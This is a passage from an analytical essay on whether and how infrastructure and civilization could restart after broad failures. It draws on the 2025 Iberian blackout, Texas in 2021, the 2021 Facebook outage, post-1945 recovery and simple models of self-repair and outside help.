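| Fuel delivery | Electricity, voice contact, payments |

Electricity can come from the grid or a generator, and voice contact from the communications network or radios. Restarting the communications network requires voice contact because engineers at different exchanges have to talk to each other.

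Suppose first that no source can start itself. The list begins empty, and each system needs electricity, which only the grid could provide. The first pass therefore adds nothing, and all four systems stay down unless someone brings in help.

If the economy has one self-starting generator and a set of battery radios, both go on the list at the start. The first pass adds communications and the second adds payments. The third adds fuel delivery, because drivers and depots can now get paid, and the fourth adds grid power. Neither the generator nor the radios alone would have added anything to the list. With only the generator, the telephone engineers could not have coordinated their work.

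A government could speed this up with a single order guaranteeing payment for fuel. Depots could then release fuel on credit, and fuel delivery would no longer need the payments system. The first pass would add communications and fuel delivery, and the second would add grid power and payments. The order would help even more if the payments system were damaged, because without the order that damage would also keep the grid down.

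The procedure doesn't account for time, which can change the answer. If each pass takes ten hours and the generator has fuel for 24, fuel delivery under the original rules starts after 30 hours. By then the generator has been off for six hours and everything it was powering has stopped again. With the credit order, fuel arrives after ten hours, while the generator is still running. The procedure also doesn't account for quantity, so a generator could count as "electricity" even if it is too small to run the depot's pumps.

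A more basic weakness is that the result is only as good as the list of requirements. Planners may leave out a dependency nobody has noticed, such as a door lock that needs the computer network. A drill can find such gaps, but only if it actually switches off the system being depended on.

### Iberia, April 2025

The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Most of the systems in the invented economy also failed there. NESO, Britain's grid operator, records that cash machines, electronic payments, mobile networks and internet services stopped along with the power. But the rest of the European grid was running normally, so Spain had an outside source of electricity almost at once. According to a timeline in *2025-April-28*, on a Valencia university's blog, operators re-energized a line from France at 12:44 and the link from Morocco 20 minutes later.

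Spain then added black starts of its own, while the Portuguese operator began with black starts at two power stations, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the European grid operators' factual report. The operator formed electrical islands around the two stations at 16:11 and 17:26, according to SEP, a Polish electrical engineers' association. The first line from Spain followed at 18:36.

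Spain had eight black-start islands running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest's account of the expert panel's investigation. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the panel's final report, lists six other areas where the attempt failed, including Galicia and Andalusia. Operators in all six had to bring in power from neighbouring zones.

Recovery was slow at first and then much faster, as expected when a grid is restarted in small blocks. At 19:37, seven hours after the collapse, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said that a fifth of demand was back, according to the trade publication Enlit. By 4:00 the next morning every substation on the Spanish transmission grid was live, and by 7:00 customers were drawing 99.95 per cent of normal demand (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

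The panel found several causes of delay. Some black-start units were hard to start. Voice systems failed at power stations and local distribution companies, so the national operators might not have been able to reach them even though their own systems kept working. The panel recommends that operators and key generators have at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't rely on public networks, and that realistic black-start tests take place every three years.

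Solar panels caused a less obvious problem. Suppose operators connect homes that draw 20 megawatts to an island, a section of the grid running on its own, and the homes have 15 megawatts of rooftop solar. The generators first have to supply the full 20 megawatts. A few minutes later the panels switch back on automatically, and the generators have to cut their output by 15 megawatts. The drop would barely affect a large grid, but it may make a small island unstable, and operators often can't see or control the panels.

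The Iberian restart is good evidence that engineers can restore a large modern grid within a day when its neighbours still have power, but weaker evidence about restarting after the whole European grid fails. The eight electrical islands and the two Portuguese black starts suggest that Iberia could have restarted alone, though it would have taken longer and the failed attempts would have been harder to recover from.

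### Texas, February 2021

Texas came close to needing a black start in much worse conditions. During Winter Storm Uri, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was unavailable for more than two days, according to FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021). This was nearly half of the state grid's highest winter demand. Early on 15 February, the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz for over four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more generators would have begun disconnecting to prevent damage, and the whole grid would probably have collapsed.

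Operators prevented a system-wide blackout in February 2021 by cutting off customers. American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* reports cuts of 20,000 megawatts in Texas, where more than 4.5 million people lost power, some of them for four days. According to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), operators made the cuts across the region to avoid "entire system blackouts".

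If the Texas grid had gone down completely, engineers might have had trouble restarting it. Federal investigators found that all 28 of the state's black-start units used natural gas as their main fuel, according to the news report *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*. During the storm, 82 per cent of them, or about 23, had an outage or other impairment. The report adds that the grid could have stayed down for weeks after a total blackout.

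The 82 per cent figure covers a storm of several days, so the units may not all have been in trouble at the same time, and a unit with reduced output may still be strong enough to start a larger plant. But the cold that was shutting down ordinary power stations was also affecting the units meant to restart them. The gas and power supplies also depended on each other, because gas fuelled some power stations and some of the equipment that produces and moves gas runs on electricity.

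An earlier federal review of nine utilities' plans found enough black-start capability despite the retirement of some units, according to Power Magazine's *Sufficient Blackstart Capability Exists on Grid, Say NERC, FERC*. However, a utility whose plan includes enough units can still lose most of them in a single cold spell.

A full tank of oil at the power station would let a unit that can burn oil start without waiting for gas. Texas RE's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability Study in the Texas Interconnection*, a later study by federal and regional staff, covers fuel switching, fuel contracts and coordination between gas and electricity companies. *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), from NERC, the continent's grid reliability body, covers the other two main American grids. Texas particularly needs working black-start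 units of its own because its connections to its neighbours are small. It could not have relied on them for a quick start, as Spain could on France.

### Facebook, October 2021

Circular dependence also occurs outside electricity systems. On 4 October 2021, Facebook and the company's other services went offline for about six hours. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to a routine maintenance command that was meant to check the capacity of the network linking its data centres but instead disconnected all of them. A bug in the software that audits such commands prevented it from blocking this one.

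The company's address servers then made the outage worse. These servers give other computers Facebook's addresses, and they stop advertising their own location if they can't reach a data centre, since this usually means their local connection is faulty. This time none of them could reach one, so they all stopped advertising their locations at once, and nobody outside could find them even though they were still running.

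Facebook's engineers would normally have fixed the network remotely, but their internal tools ran on the same network or relied on the same address servers. The company's separate backup route to its equipment was also down. This was a small version of a problem Sienicki and Sienicki describe, that the same infrastructure may serve both to prevent a catastrophe and to recover from one.

Facebook sent people to its data centres to restore service. They could travel because roads and cars did not depend on Facebook's network. Security measures slowed them down because the company had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even with physical access. Facebook still thought the extra security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

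Once the network was back, the engineers returned traffic to it gradually, much as grid operators add load in blocks. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden surge could have caused new failures. The company had practised for this in its "storm" drills, in which staff deliberately took services, data centres and whole regions offline. But staff had never simulated the loss of the network that connected them all, which may be why nobody had found the circular dependency in advance.

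### Restarting an economy

A national economy has far more parts than a power grid, and it has no operator with a plan for starting them in order. *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) combines maps of the industry that nuclear weapons would destroy with historical evidence on how local industrial losses spread through supply chains. It estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could directly destroy 3 per cent of the world's industrial infrastructure but reduce industrial output by as much as 25 per cent.

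If the destroyed factories are about as productive as the average, 22 of those 25 percentage points come from factories the weapons did not damage. These factories still have their machines and workers but are short of parts, materials or customers. To restart them, people have to find new suppliers or do without the missing input.

Stopped systems can often be started again. In March 2011, an earthquake in Japan shut a factory that made a large share of the small control chips in the world's cars. Carmakers had few other suppliers, so they and other customers sent up to about 2,500 workers a day to help with repairs, and production resumed in roughly three months. The factory got this much help because many firms outside the damaged area needed it running and had nothing more urgent to do. After a nuclear war, thousands of factories would need such help at the same time.

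The 25 per cent estimate may therefore be too low, because the historical evidence behind it comes from local losses that the rest of the world could help make up for. But firms redesign products and use substitutes over time, so the worst of the shortage might not last. Blouin and colleagues also warn that high-altitude nuclear explosions, which can damage electrical equipment over large areas, might worsen the disruption, though these effects are poorly understood. A world with three-quarters of its industry running would still have a lot of capacity to restart the rest. The estimate shows how a small direct loss can stop many undamaged factories, but not that people would be unable to restart them.

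For a restart to spread through an economy, the parts already running must produce more than they use. Suppose a generator burns 50 tonnes of diesel a day and its electricity runs a small refinery. If the refinery makes 80 tonnes a day, 30 are left for lorries, farms and a second generator. If it makes only 40, a stock of 500 tonnes would cover the daily shortfall for 50 days. Both cases would pass the test for circular dependence, but only in the first could the restart continue without outside help.

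A power company can repair one damaged substation with working parts from another, which reconnects some customers quickly. But each repair uses up part of a fixed stock, and eventually someone has to make new parts. If the factories that make them have no electricity, the company has to choose whether to use its last parts to reconnect homes or those factories.

### Automation and operating by hand

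Manual operation can break a circular dependency because it lets crews restart equipment without computers or data links. In December 2015, attackers took remote control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies could no longer trust their control systems, so crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. This worked because the breakers still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

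Automation can erode that knowledge, even in experts. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients might explain some of the drop. It is also indirect evidence about power stations, where the work is different and regulators often require drills.

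A full black start is so rare that many grid operators will never carry one out, so their skill at it would fade even without automation. Automation affects their skill at the more routine switching and fault-finding that a black start also requires. The Iberian panel's recommendations would help with both kinds of skill. The panel wants national operators, local distributors and power companies to train together at least every three years on tasks such as joining islands, because misunderstandings between them can cause severe delays.

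The Iberian blackout is also evidence for more automation. Spanish operators could have lowered the rising voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that they switched on by hand. About 58 per cent of this capacity was connected when the crisis began, and the voltage rose too fast for operators to connect the rest, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the presentation of the final report. The panel recommends automatic control. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* also lists a lack of automation among the factors behind the collapse.

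Automation can also shorten a blackout. Some utilities have switches that locate a fault, isolate it, and reroute power to the customers beyond it without waiting for a crew. In 2014 the US Department of Energy reported that such systems had cut the number of customers losing power in an outage by up to 45 per cent and the total minutes of interruption by up to 51 per cent.

These switches draw power from a neighbouring line that is still live, and they need communications, so they work very well for common local faults but are of little use when the whole grid is dead. A utility that installs them will probably have shorter outages in most years, but its crews will get less practice at restoring power by hand, which they will need most in the rare failure that also disables the switches.

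Utilities can use automation and still be able to restart by hand if they keep the manual controls, pay for training and run some drills with the automatic systems off. This costs money every year but shows no benefit in most years, so managers may be tempted to cut it. If a control room adopts AI to diagnose faults and the model runs in a distant data centre, the restart will also depend on electricity there and a working data link, unless the operators can still diagnose faults themselves.

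## Irreversibility: slow recovery or none

People who can't restart a system this year may rebuild it in ten years, or their grandchildren may. The EU AI Act uses the word "irreversible" in its definition of a serious incident, but it is very hard to show that a civilization could never recover.

### Three claims about recovery

Writers on collapse often merge three claims: that a society has not recovered by a given date, that it can recover only over generations, and that it can never recover. Anyone can check the first by waiting until that date. The second requires an estimate of how fast people could rebuild. The third requires a reason why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed, including outside help, substitutes and starting again from simpler technology. Hysteresis, in which a system stays in its new state after the original cause is removed, is not enough to show this,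 because people may still be able to push the system back.

Even centuries without recovery do not show that a loss is permanent. Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants in the second century and only tens of thousands for much of the Middle Ages, but it passed a million again in the 1930s.

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that an assessment that measures failure to recover by some date should report exactly that, because permanence needs its own evidence. They also separate an outcome from its probability. A low estimated chance of recovery describes uncertainty about the future and does not mean that the loss is already permanent.

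In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable collapse, humans survive but cannot rebuild civilization. Ord doubts that a collapse would be permanent. He notes that isolated peoples established civilization independently at least seven times, without the tools, crops and books that survivors would inherit.

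### An identity, not an estimate

Sienicki and Sienicki write p for the probability of a catastrophe. They write Q for the probability that humanity, given the catastrophe, avoids every permanent endpoint, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The existential risk that runs through catastrophe is then

p(1 − Q)

This is their bookkeeping formula in a shorter notation, an identity that holds whatever the numbers are.

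Suppose two analysts agree that the probability of a catastrophe over the next century, p, is 2 per cent. One thinks recovery is almost certain and sets its probability, Q, at 0.999, which gives an existential risk of 0.002 per cent. The other sets Q at 0.5, which gives a risk of 1 per cent, 500 times as high.

Multiplying the chances of avoiding each of the three endpoints gives Q, the chance of avoiding all of them, only if the endpoints are independent. If each chance is 0.9, multiplying gives 0.73. But Q is 0.9 if the three endpoints always occur together, and 0.7 if no two ever do.

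A good policy can also lower Q. Suppose p is 10 per cent, with 9.5 points from recoverable catastrophes and 0.5 points from permanent ones, so Q is 0.95. A new safeguard removes 5 points of the recoverable risk and 0.1 points of the permanent risk. Now p is 4.9 per cent and Q is 4.5 / 4.9, or about 0.92. The remaining catastrophes are harder to recover from on average, but existential risk has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore advise comparing the whole product rather than Q alone. They add a separate term for existential outcomes that involve no catastrophe.

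### The argument that industry would not return

The argument for permanent collapse has four premises:

1. A worldwide collapse leaves the survivors without working industry.
2. To rebuild it, they need concentrated energy, technical knowledge, enough people to specialize, and institutions that allow investment and experiment.
3. At least one of these would be missing everywhere.
4. It would stay missing for as long as humans survive.

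The fourth premise separates a permanent collapse from a slow recovery, and it has to hold for at least one of the four requirements.

Britain's early industrialists burned coal from shallow seams, and miners have since taken most of the coal that was easiest to reach. Deep mines and offshore wells need pumps, steel and electricity, which a collapsed society would lack. Coal takes millions of years to form, so unlike a shortage of engineers, this obstacle would not ease with time.

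But a lot of coal is still within reach. Britain produced about 15 million tonnes in 1800, and a single open-pit mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, has recently produced more than three times that in a year. Survivors would not have its giant excavators, but they could dig by hand at an exposed seam if the pit had not flooded. Ord thinks abandoned mines would make coal easier to reach than it was in the eighteenth century. His argument gets weaker as people keep burning the most accessible coal.

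Charcoal could replace coal in ironmaking for an early industrial economy, but not for the present one. Some Brazilian furnaces already use it. A hectare of managed woodland might supply enough charcoal to make roughly one tonne of iron a year. At that rate, the world's 1870 output of about 12 million tonnes would take about 12 million hectares, a little less than the area of England. Today's output of nearly 2 billion tonnes of steel would take almost half the world's forests.

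The survivors would need less new iron than the Victorians did, because they could reuse what was in the ruins. Ord points out that reforging old railings is much easier than smelting ore. Remelting aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make it from ore. Rivers and wind can also provide some electricity. During the siege of Goražde in the Bosnian War, residents built small floating generators from car alternators and scrap. However, steel rusts and every collapse would leave less to salvage, so these arguments for recovery are weaker if civilization collapses repeatedly.

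**Knowledge.** People can lose a technique while its products are still standing. After the western Roman empire fell, European builders largely stopped making Roman-style concrete and had no comparable material in wide use until the modern era, even though the Pantheon still stood in Rome and monks copied the architect Vitruvius's account of how to make concrete. Small groups are especially at risk because a skill can be lost when the few people who have it die.

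The usual reply is that libraries now hold many copies of most important technical books. Luisa Rodriguez tested a small part of this reply in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*. She considered several expeditions of European explorers who died where local people lived well, such as the Franklin expedition in the Arctic, and searched a popular survival handbook for the facts that would have helped them. She easily found almost all of these facts, and close substitutes for the rest.

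Someone who has read that seals breathe through holes in the ice may still not know how to catch one. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) applies the philosophers' distinction between "knowledge-that" and "knowledge-how" to the archives that people might leave for survivors. Survivors might have to decipher an archive before they could use it. Much recent knowledge also exists only on computers, and people would need electricity and working machines to read it.

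Survivors would still have one large advantage over the original inventors, because they would know what was possible. Rodriguez cites prisoners in the Second World War who made radio receivers from salvaged wire, rusty razor blades and pencil graphite. They could because someone in the camp already understood radio. A generation that had only seen dead radios would find it harder, but would at least know that radios had once transmitted voices.

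**Population.** Too few people might survive to continue the species, or to support the many specialists that industry requires. Most of the detailed work concerns extinction. Rodriguez defines civilizational collapse in terms of infrastructure, as the simultaneous failure of nearly all the world's critical systems for over six months. The imagined three-month failure of every grid would not meet this definition. She judges how likely extinction would be within about a generation after each of three catastrophes.

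| Initial deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case, she does not expect critical systems to fail everywhere, though some of the experts she cites do. If they did fail, she thinks the leftover supplies would last billions of people several months to a year. Violent competition would then reduce the population to perhaps 10 to 100 million, and supplies might last them a year to a decade or more. During this "grace period", people could learn to farm, fish and hunt. Cole and colleagues calculated that farms without industry could feed everyone, so she is much more pessimistic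 about cooperation than they are.

Her 90 per cent case is a nuclear war that blocks sunlight. She cites models in which temperatures fall by 10 to 30 degrees Celsius in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5 to 10 degrees in the Southern. Farming might continue in places such as Australia and New Zealand, and the cooling would last a decade at most.

In the worst case, war with nuclear and biological weapons leaves the survivors so scattered that many groups might be too small to last. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people. She expects small groups to find each other at water sources, on roads and in the ruins of cities, and to merge once they fear disease and violence less. She calls extinction in this scenario "fairly likely" in one sentence of her essay, but "fairly unlikely" in the summary and conclusion. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when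 the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

She supports these judgements with a simple calculation. If n separate groups each have an independent probability d of dying out, the probability that all of them die out is dⁿ. With 800 groups of 1,000 people and d = 0.99, this is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same d, it is 45 per cent, though she thinks 0.99 is too pessimistic for groups of that size.

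The calculation depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there were a 5 per cent chance that one common cause, such as a persistent disease, would kill every group, the total risk with 800 groups would rise from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 20, and more groups would not lower it below that. She argues that distance and poor transport would keep the groups' fates largely separate, and that past regional disasters never threatened the whole species. This is reasonable for droughts and storms, but less so for the cause of a catastrophe that had just killed 99.99 per cent of people. She also spent only an hour or so on some of these questions and calls the work a first step.

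Even if ten thousand survivors could continue the species, they could not staff a steelworks and the mines, farms and schools it depends on. If their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, they would reach 10 million in about 700 years. At 0.1 per cent, it would take about 7,000 years. Starting from so few people would therefore very likely make recovery slow, but it is only a weak reason to expect no recovery, unless some other obstacle keeps the population small.

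Groups that seized food and weapons after a collapse might rule by forced labour and suppress any learning that threatened them. Harsh institutions can last a long time; Russian law bound serfs to the land from 1649 until 1861.

Such institutions would block recovery permanently only if they lasted everywhere. In a world of many separate groups, one that allowed trade and invention would probably grow stronger, and its neighbours would have to copy it or risk conquest. Russia, for example, freed its serfs soon after losing the Crimean War to more industrial powers, partly because of the defeat. A single world regime could avoid this pressure, but it would need modern communications and transport to control the whole planet, so it would be Ord's unrecoverable dystopia rather than a collapse of industry. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise note that a recoverable collapse could coexist with permanent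 disempowerment.

A more general doubt is whether the first industrialization was a fluke. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but industrialization began only in Britain and spread before anyone else could achieve it separately. Song-dynasty China had blast furnaces, printing and a large iron industry by the eleventh century, yet did not build steam-powered factories. One case is too few to judge how likely another would be, but survivors would know from the start that industrialization is possible.

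The replies to these four obstacles give good reasons to doubt that any obstacle would prevent recovery everywhere and forever, but they are much less reassuring about how long recovery would take. The obstacles could also reinforce each other. A small population has fewer people to cut wood for charcoal, and if they spend all their time on food and fuel, they have none left to teach chemistry.

### Where "unrecoverable" begins

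Rodriguez assessed extinction and did not need to define recovery, but anyone who uses her results to argue that civilization would recover needs a definition. Writers on the subject have used "recovery" to mean the return of industry, the return of today's technology, or the ability to settle space. A society with steam railways and telegraphs would have recovered only in the first sense. Sienicki and Sienicki require "sufficient" capacity for a viable human future, not a copy of the present, but they leave open how much is enough.

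"Unrecoverable" has a similar problem. If it means that recovery is strictly impossible, hardly any collapse with survivors would qualify, because someone can nearly always imagine a far-fetched way back. If it means that recovery is unlikely, there is no natural threshold, since a 1 per cent chance of recovery differs from a 3 per cent chance only in degree. Even a financial crisis might slightly reduce the chance of a good long-term future, so this reading leaves no sharp line between recoverable and unrecoverable disasters. Ord partly accepts this, as his definition of existential catastrophe includes cases with a remote chance of recovery and leaves the threshold vague.

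A defender of the distinction can reply that the chance of recovery is a matter of degree, but humanity will either regain the lost capacities or fail to, even though nobody can know which at the time. Using the identity p(1 − Q) requires defining the outcomes and the period over which to judge them, but not a cut-off for how unlikely recovery must be.

Slow recovery also carries a risk of becoming no recovery. Suppose survivors have a 1 in 10,000 chance of regaining industry in any given year. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) argued from the age of our species that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. Taking that upper figure, the chance that industry returns before a natural extinction is

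(1/10,000) / (1/10,000 + 1/87,000) ≈ 0.90

A collapse that most people would call recoverable would then have about a 10 per cent chance of being permanent. The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the chance of success is the same every year. That chance may rise as people learn from failed attempts, or fall if they run out of salvaged metal.

### A simulation of collapse and recovery

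Blanco and colleagues simulated ten imagined futures over 1,000 years, including an authoritarian state short of resources and a stable "Golden Age". In each, a civilization starts with a stock of resources, R₀, and uses up an amount δ every year while its technology grows by a fixed step. It collapses when the stock reaches zero or a random hazard strikes. It then loses part of its technology and stays inactive for a set recovery period, after which its stock returns to a fraction r_f of the original.

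The main result is the "duty cycle", the share of the 1,000 years in which the civilization is active. In the scenario called "Living with the Land", R₀ is 600, δ is 2.5, r_f is 0.10, the recovery period is 100 years and there are no random hazards. The first stock lasts 600 / 2.5 = 240 years. After a century of inactivity, the new stock of 60 lasts 24 years, and this cycle repeats. Six of these short periods fit in the remaining time, so the civilization is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years. Blanco and colleagues report a duty cycle of about 0.38, the lowest of the ten scenarios. If r_f were 0.80, the same arithmetic would give 700 active years.

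In the seven scenarios that always collapsed, the recovery fraction r_f and the depletion rate δ usually had the most effect, except in one high-risk scenario where the random hazard mattered most. Small changes in r_f or δ sometimes had large effects near a threshold and little effect elsewhere. Blanco and colleagues link r_f to measures such as seed vaults and archives of essential knowledge, and δ to recycling and renewable energy.

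These results follow closely from the assumptions. Blanco and colleagues chose the values for collapse and recovery to fit each story, and acknowledge that they did not base them on observation. The two scenarios that never collapsed could not have collapsed, because they include no resource depletion or hazards. The share of technology that survived a collapse had almost no effect, because the model counts a civilization as active whenever it has resources, however primitive it has become. This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that a civilization's fate is "less a matter of luck than of design", because they chose both the design of each scenario and the odds it faced.

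The simulation also cannot test whether a collapse would be permanent, because it assumes recovery. Some resources return after every recovery period, so every civilization restarts unless the 1,000-year run ends first. The model can show how often and for how long this assumed recovery might be interrupted.

### Germany and Japan after 1945

A steep fall in industrial output can be reversed within a decade, as it was in West Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Bombing had burned more than 60 Japanese cities and destroyed about a fifth of the homes in what became West Germany. In 1946, industrial output in both places was roughly a third of its mid-1930s level. West Germany passed its pre-war level by about 1950, and Japan did so in the early 1950s.

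Much of what West German industry needed had survived the war. Economic historians estimate that factories there had more equipment in 1945 than in 1936, because wartime investment had exceeded the losses. The worst shortages were of food, coal and working railways. Many engineers and skilled workers were still alive, and millions of refugees from the east added to the workforce.

The United States, whose own factories were undamaged, also sent about $1.4 billion in Marshall Plan aid to West Germany and roughly $2 billion in aid to Japan, much of it food and raw materials. Historians disagree about how much the Marshall Plan mattered, since West German output was already rising when most of the goods arrived. East Germany received no Marshall aid and lost much more equipment to Soviet dismantling, yet it too regained its pre-war industrial output within about a decade. Large-scale aid may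 therefore have affected how fast countries recovered more than whether they did.

For a time, a political choice held German industry back. In 1946 the Allies limited steel production to 5.8 million tonnes a year, well under half the pre-war level. The British and Americans raised the limit for their zones in 1947, largely because they wanted Germany to support the recovery of Western Europe.

These recoveries are good evidence that ruined cities and idle factories do not make a loss permanent. They are much weaker evidence about a worldwide collapse, because knowledge, coal and foreign suppliers remained available and a far smaller share of people died. The war killed roughly 10% of Germany's people and 4% of Japan's, whereas Rodriguez's mildest case starts with half the world's people dead.

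## Combining the four properties into one test

The recoveries of West Germany and Japan after 1945 show that a society can do very badly on one of the four properties without collapsing. A test for collapse has to combine the properties, and the result depends on how it combines them.

### Three ways to combine them

Under the strictest test, a failure counts as a collapse only if it is broad, long, beyond restart and irreversible. This discourages exaggeration, but a failure that emptied cities and stopped industry worldwide for 200 years would not count if people later rebuilt, because it was not irreversible. The test is also hard to apply during an event, since nobody can yet confirm that the loss is permanent.

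A weighted score is more flexible. An analyst rates each property from 0 to 100, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. The United States scores cyber incidents this way, combining eight categories, including recoverability and cross-sector dependency, into a number between 0 and 100, according to *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* say the agency uses the system to judge how serious an incident is for the whole country. The weights are a matter of judgement. The public calculator, NCCIC's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, uses notional values that organizations are meant to adapt to their own needs.

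A score is useful for deciding which of many reports to read first, but a high rating on one property can make up for a zero on another. With four equal weights, a mining town whose residents leave for good after it loses its power line rates 0 for breadth and 100 for everything else, which gives 75. A worldwide breakdown that lasts a century and then ends might rate 100 for breadth, 100 for duration, 80 for lost restart capacity and 0 for irreversibility, which gives a lower score of 70.

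Raising the weight on breadth to 70 per cent and giving the other properties 10 per cent each corrects this but creates a new error. A one-day worldwide outage scores 70, while a century-long breakdown of half the world scores 53. Multiplying the ratings instead of adding them does not help either, because a single zero makes the whole score zero, so a failure must again have all four properties.

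The third method is to look for a causal chain. A broad failure removes outside help, so crews restart systems more slowly and stocks run out before they finish. Workers then leave or die, and the society permanently loses its capacity. The CrowdStrike failure was extremely broad but did not start such a chain, because most organizations could restart their own computers. In Puerto Rico the chain stopped later, when supplies from the mainland replaced the stocks that had run out.

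The chain misses collapses that happen in a different order. Suppose a pandemic killed most of the people who run the world's power stations, refineries and ports over two years. The lights would stay on at first, and then plants would fail one by one with nobody to restart them. This collapse would not begin with a broad outage. Analysts could add more chains for this and similar cases, though the list might never be complete. The chain is still the best of the three methods because it shows which step people could interrupt. Its final step, the loss of capacity "for good", needs more thought.

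### Whether a collapse has to be irreversible

Irreversibility could reasonably be part of the definition. To someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, a collapse that ends after two centuries is much less serious than one that never ends. A strict definition would also stop people from calling every large disaster a civilizational collapse.

Requiring a collapse to be irreversible would exclude most of the standard examples, since new states eventually formed in western Europe and Mesopotamia. Cumming and Peterson require only that the consequences outlast a generation. A strict definition would also set the chance of recovery at zero, when that chance should be estimated from evidence. Simulations like Blanco and colleagues', in which civilizations collapse and recover repeatedly, would then be contradictory.

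Several authors distinguish collapse from permanent collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that two catastrophes with similar losses could lead to very different futures if only one leaves people with the knowledge and coordination to rebuild. Arnscheidt and colleagues define global collapse by function, as a rapid change to a state in which the global system no longer provides for the material subsistence of most people. They say it is unclear whether people could recover from such a collapse, so their definition does not require permanence.

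*Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a UN briefing (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), distinguishes global catastrophes from existential risks by whether recovery is possible. Recovery is possible after a global catastrophe, while an existential risk could cause extinction or "the irreversible collapse of society worldwide". This wording implies that some collapses are reversible, since "irreversible" would otherwise be redundant.

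It is therefore better to use irreversibility to define a separate category, worse than collapse. The disadvantage is that "collapse" then covers a breakdown of thirty years as well as one of a thousand, so anyone who predicts a collapse should also say how long they expect it to last. The causal chain also needs a new final step, such as the point at which the parts of society that still work can no longer repair the rest and nobody else can supply enough help.

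### A model of self-repair and outside help

A simple equation shows how such a point can arise:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − c) + h

Here x is the share of the economy that is working, c is the share it needs to repair itself, and h is the share that outside helpers restore per unit of time. (In the earlier formula for stocks, c stood for consumption.) When x is above c, repairs outpace breakdowns and x rises, while below c the reverse happens. Ecologists use the same kind of equation for animals that die out when they become too sparse to find mates.

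The model is only an illustration, and none of its numbers come from data. With c = 0.3, an almost intact economy recovers half of a small loss in about one unit of time. Calling that unit a month makes the results easier to follow.

Suppose a failure cuts x to 0.2 and no help comes. Then dx/dt = 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.016. The economy loses another 1.6 percentage points in about the first month and keeps falling toward zero. If x had fallen only to 0.4, it would have recovered without help.

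Help of h = 0.018 reverses the fall if it starts at once, when the economy is losing 0.016 a month. If the help starts two months late, x has dropped to about 0.165 and the economy is losing almost 0.019 a month, so the same help is no longer enough. The economy settles at x = 0.1 and stays there for as long as the help continues. Ossandón and Castro Santis (2018), in *Effects of density-dependent migration on a population subjected to Allee effect*, describe a similar state as "precarious subsistence". In their model, new animals keep arriving but never revive the population.

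If h is above about 0.0193, the economy recovers from every starting point, even a complete stop. But recovery is extremely slow when h is just above that value.

| Help (h) | Time from a complete stop to 90 per cent working |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 months |
| 0.03 | 27 months |
| 0.02 | About 10 years |
| 0.0193 | About 52 years |

With h = 0.02, the economy takes about a year and a half to reach x = 0.1 and then almost seven years to get from 0.1 to 0.2. It then reaches 0.9 in less than two years. Someone who surveyed it in the fifth year would find almost no growth and might conclude that it was permanently stuck, although it was already recovering.

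Mathematicians call this bottleneck a ghost. With slightly less help, x would have a stable resting point there, and even without one, x still changes slowly near that place. Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, cite evidence of ghosts in shallow lakes, neurons and cells. The delay follows an inverse square-root law, so it roughly doubles if the margin above the critical value shrinks to a quarter. Canela, Alsedà and colleagues (2021) derive this law for a simple ecological model in *Dynamical mechanism behind ghosts unveiled in a map complexification*.

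After a worldwide failure, help has to come from stocks and from any places that still work. Suppose x has fallen to 0.2 and the world's reserves could restore 0.15 of the economy in total. If people use them at 0.02 a month, they last seven and a half months and x reaches only about 0.25, so the fall resumes. If people use them at 0.05 a month, x passes 0.3 in about two and a half months and the economy can then repair itself. Using reserves quickly is therefore better in the model, but a real society may have to ration food until the next harvest.

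Breadth affects the model twice, since a wider failure lowers the starting value of x and leaves fewer places to provide h. Restart capacity determines c. If crews forget how to work by hand and c rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the help needed to guarantee recovery rises from about 0.019 to 0.032. Duration is the time that x spends below the level people need, so the other quantities determine it.

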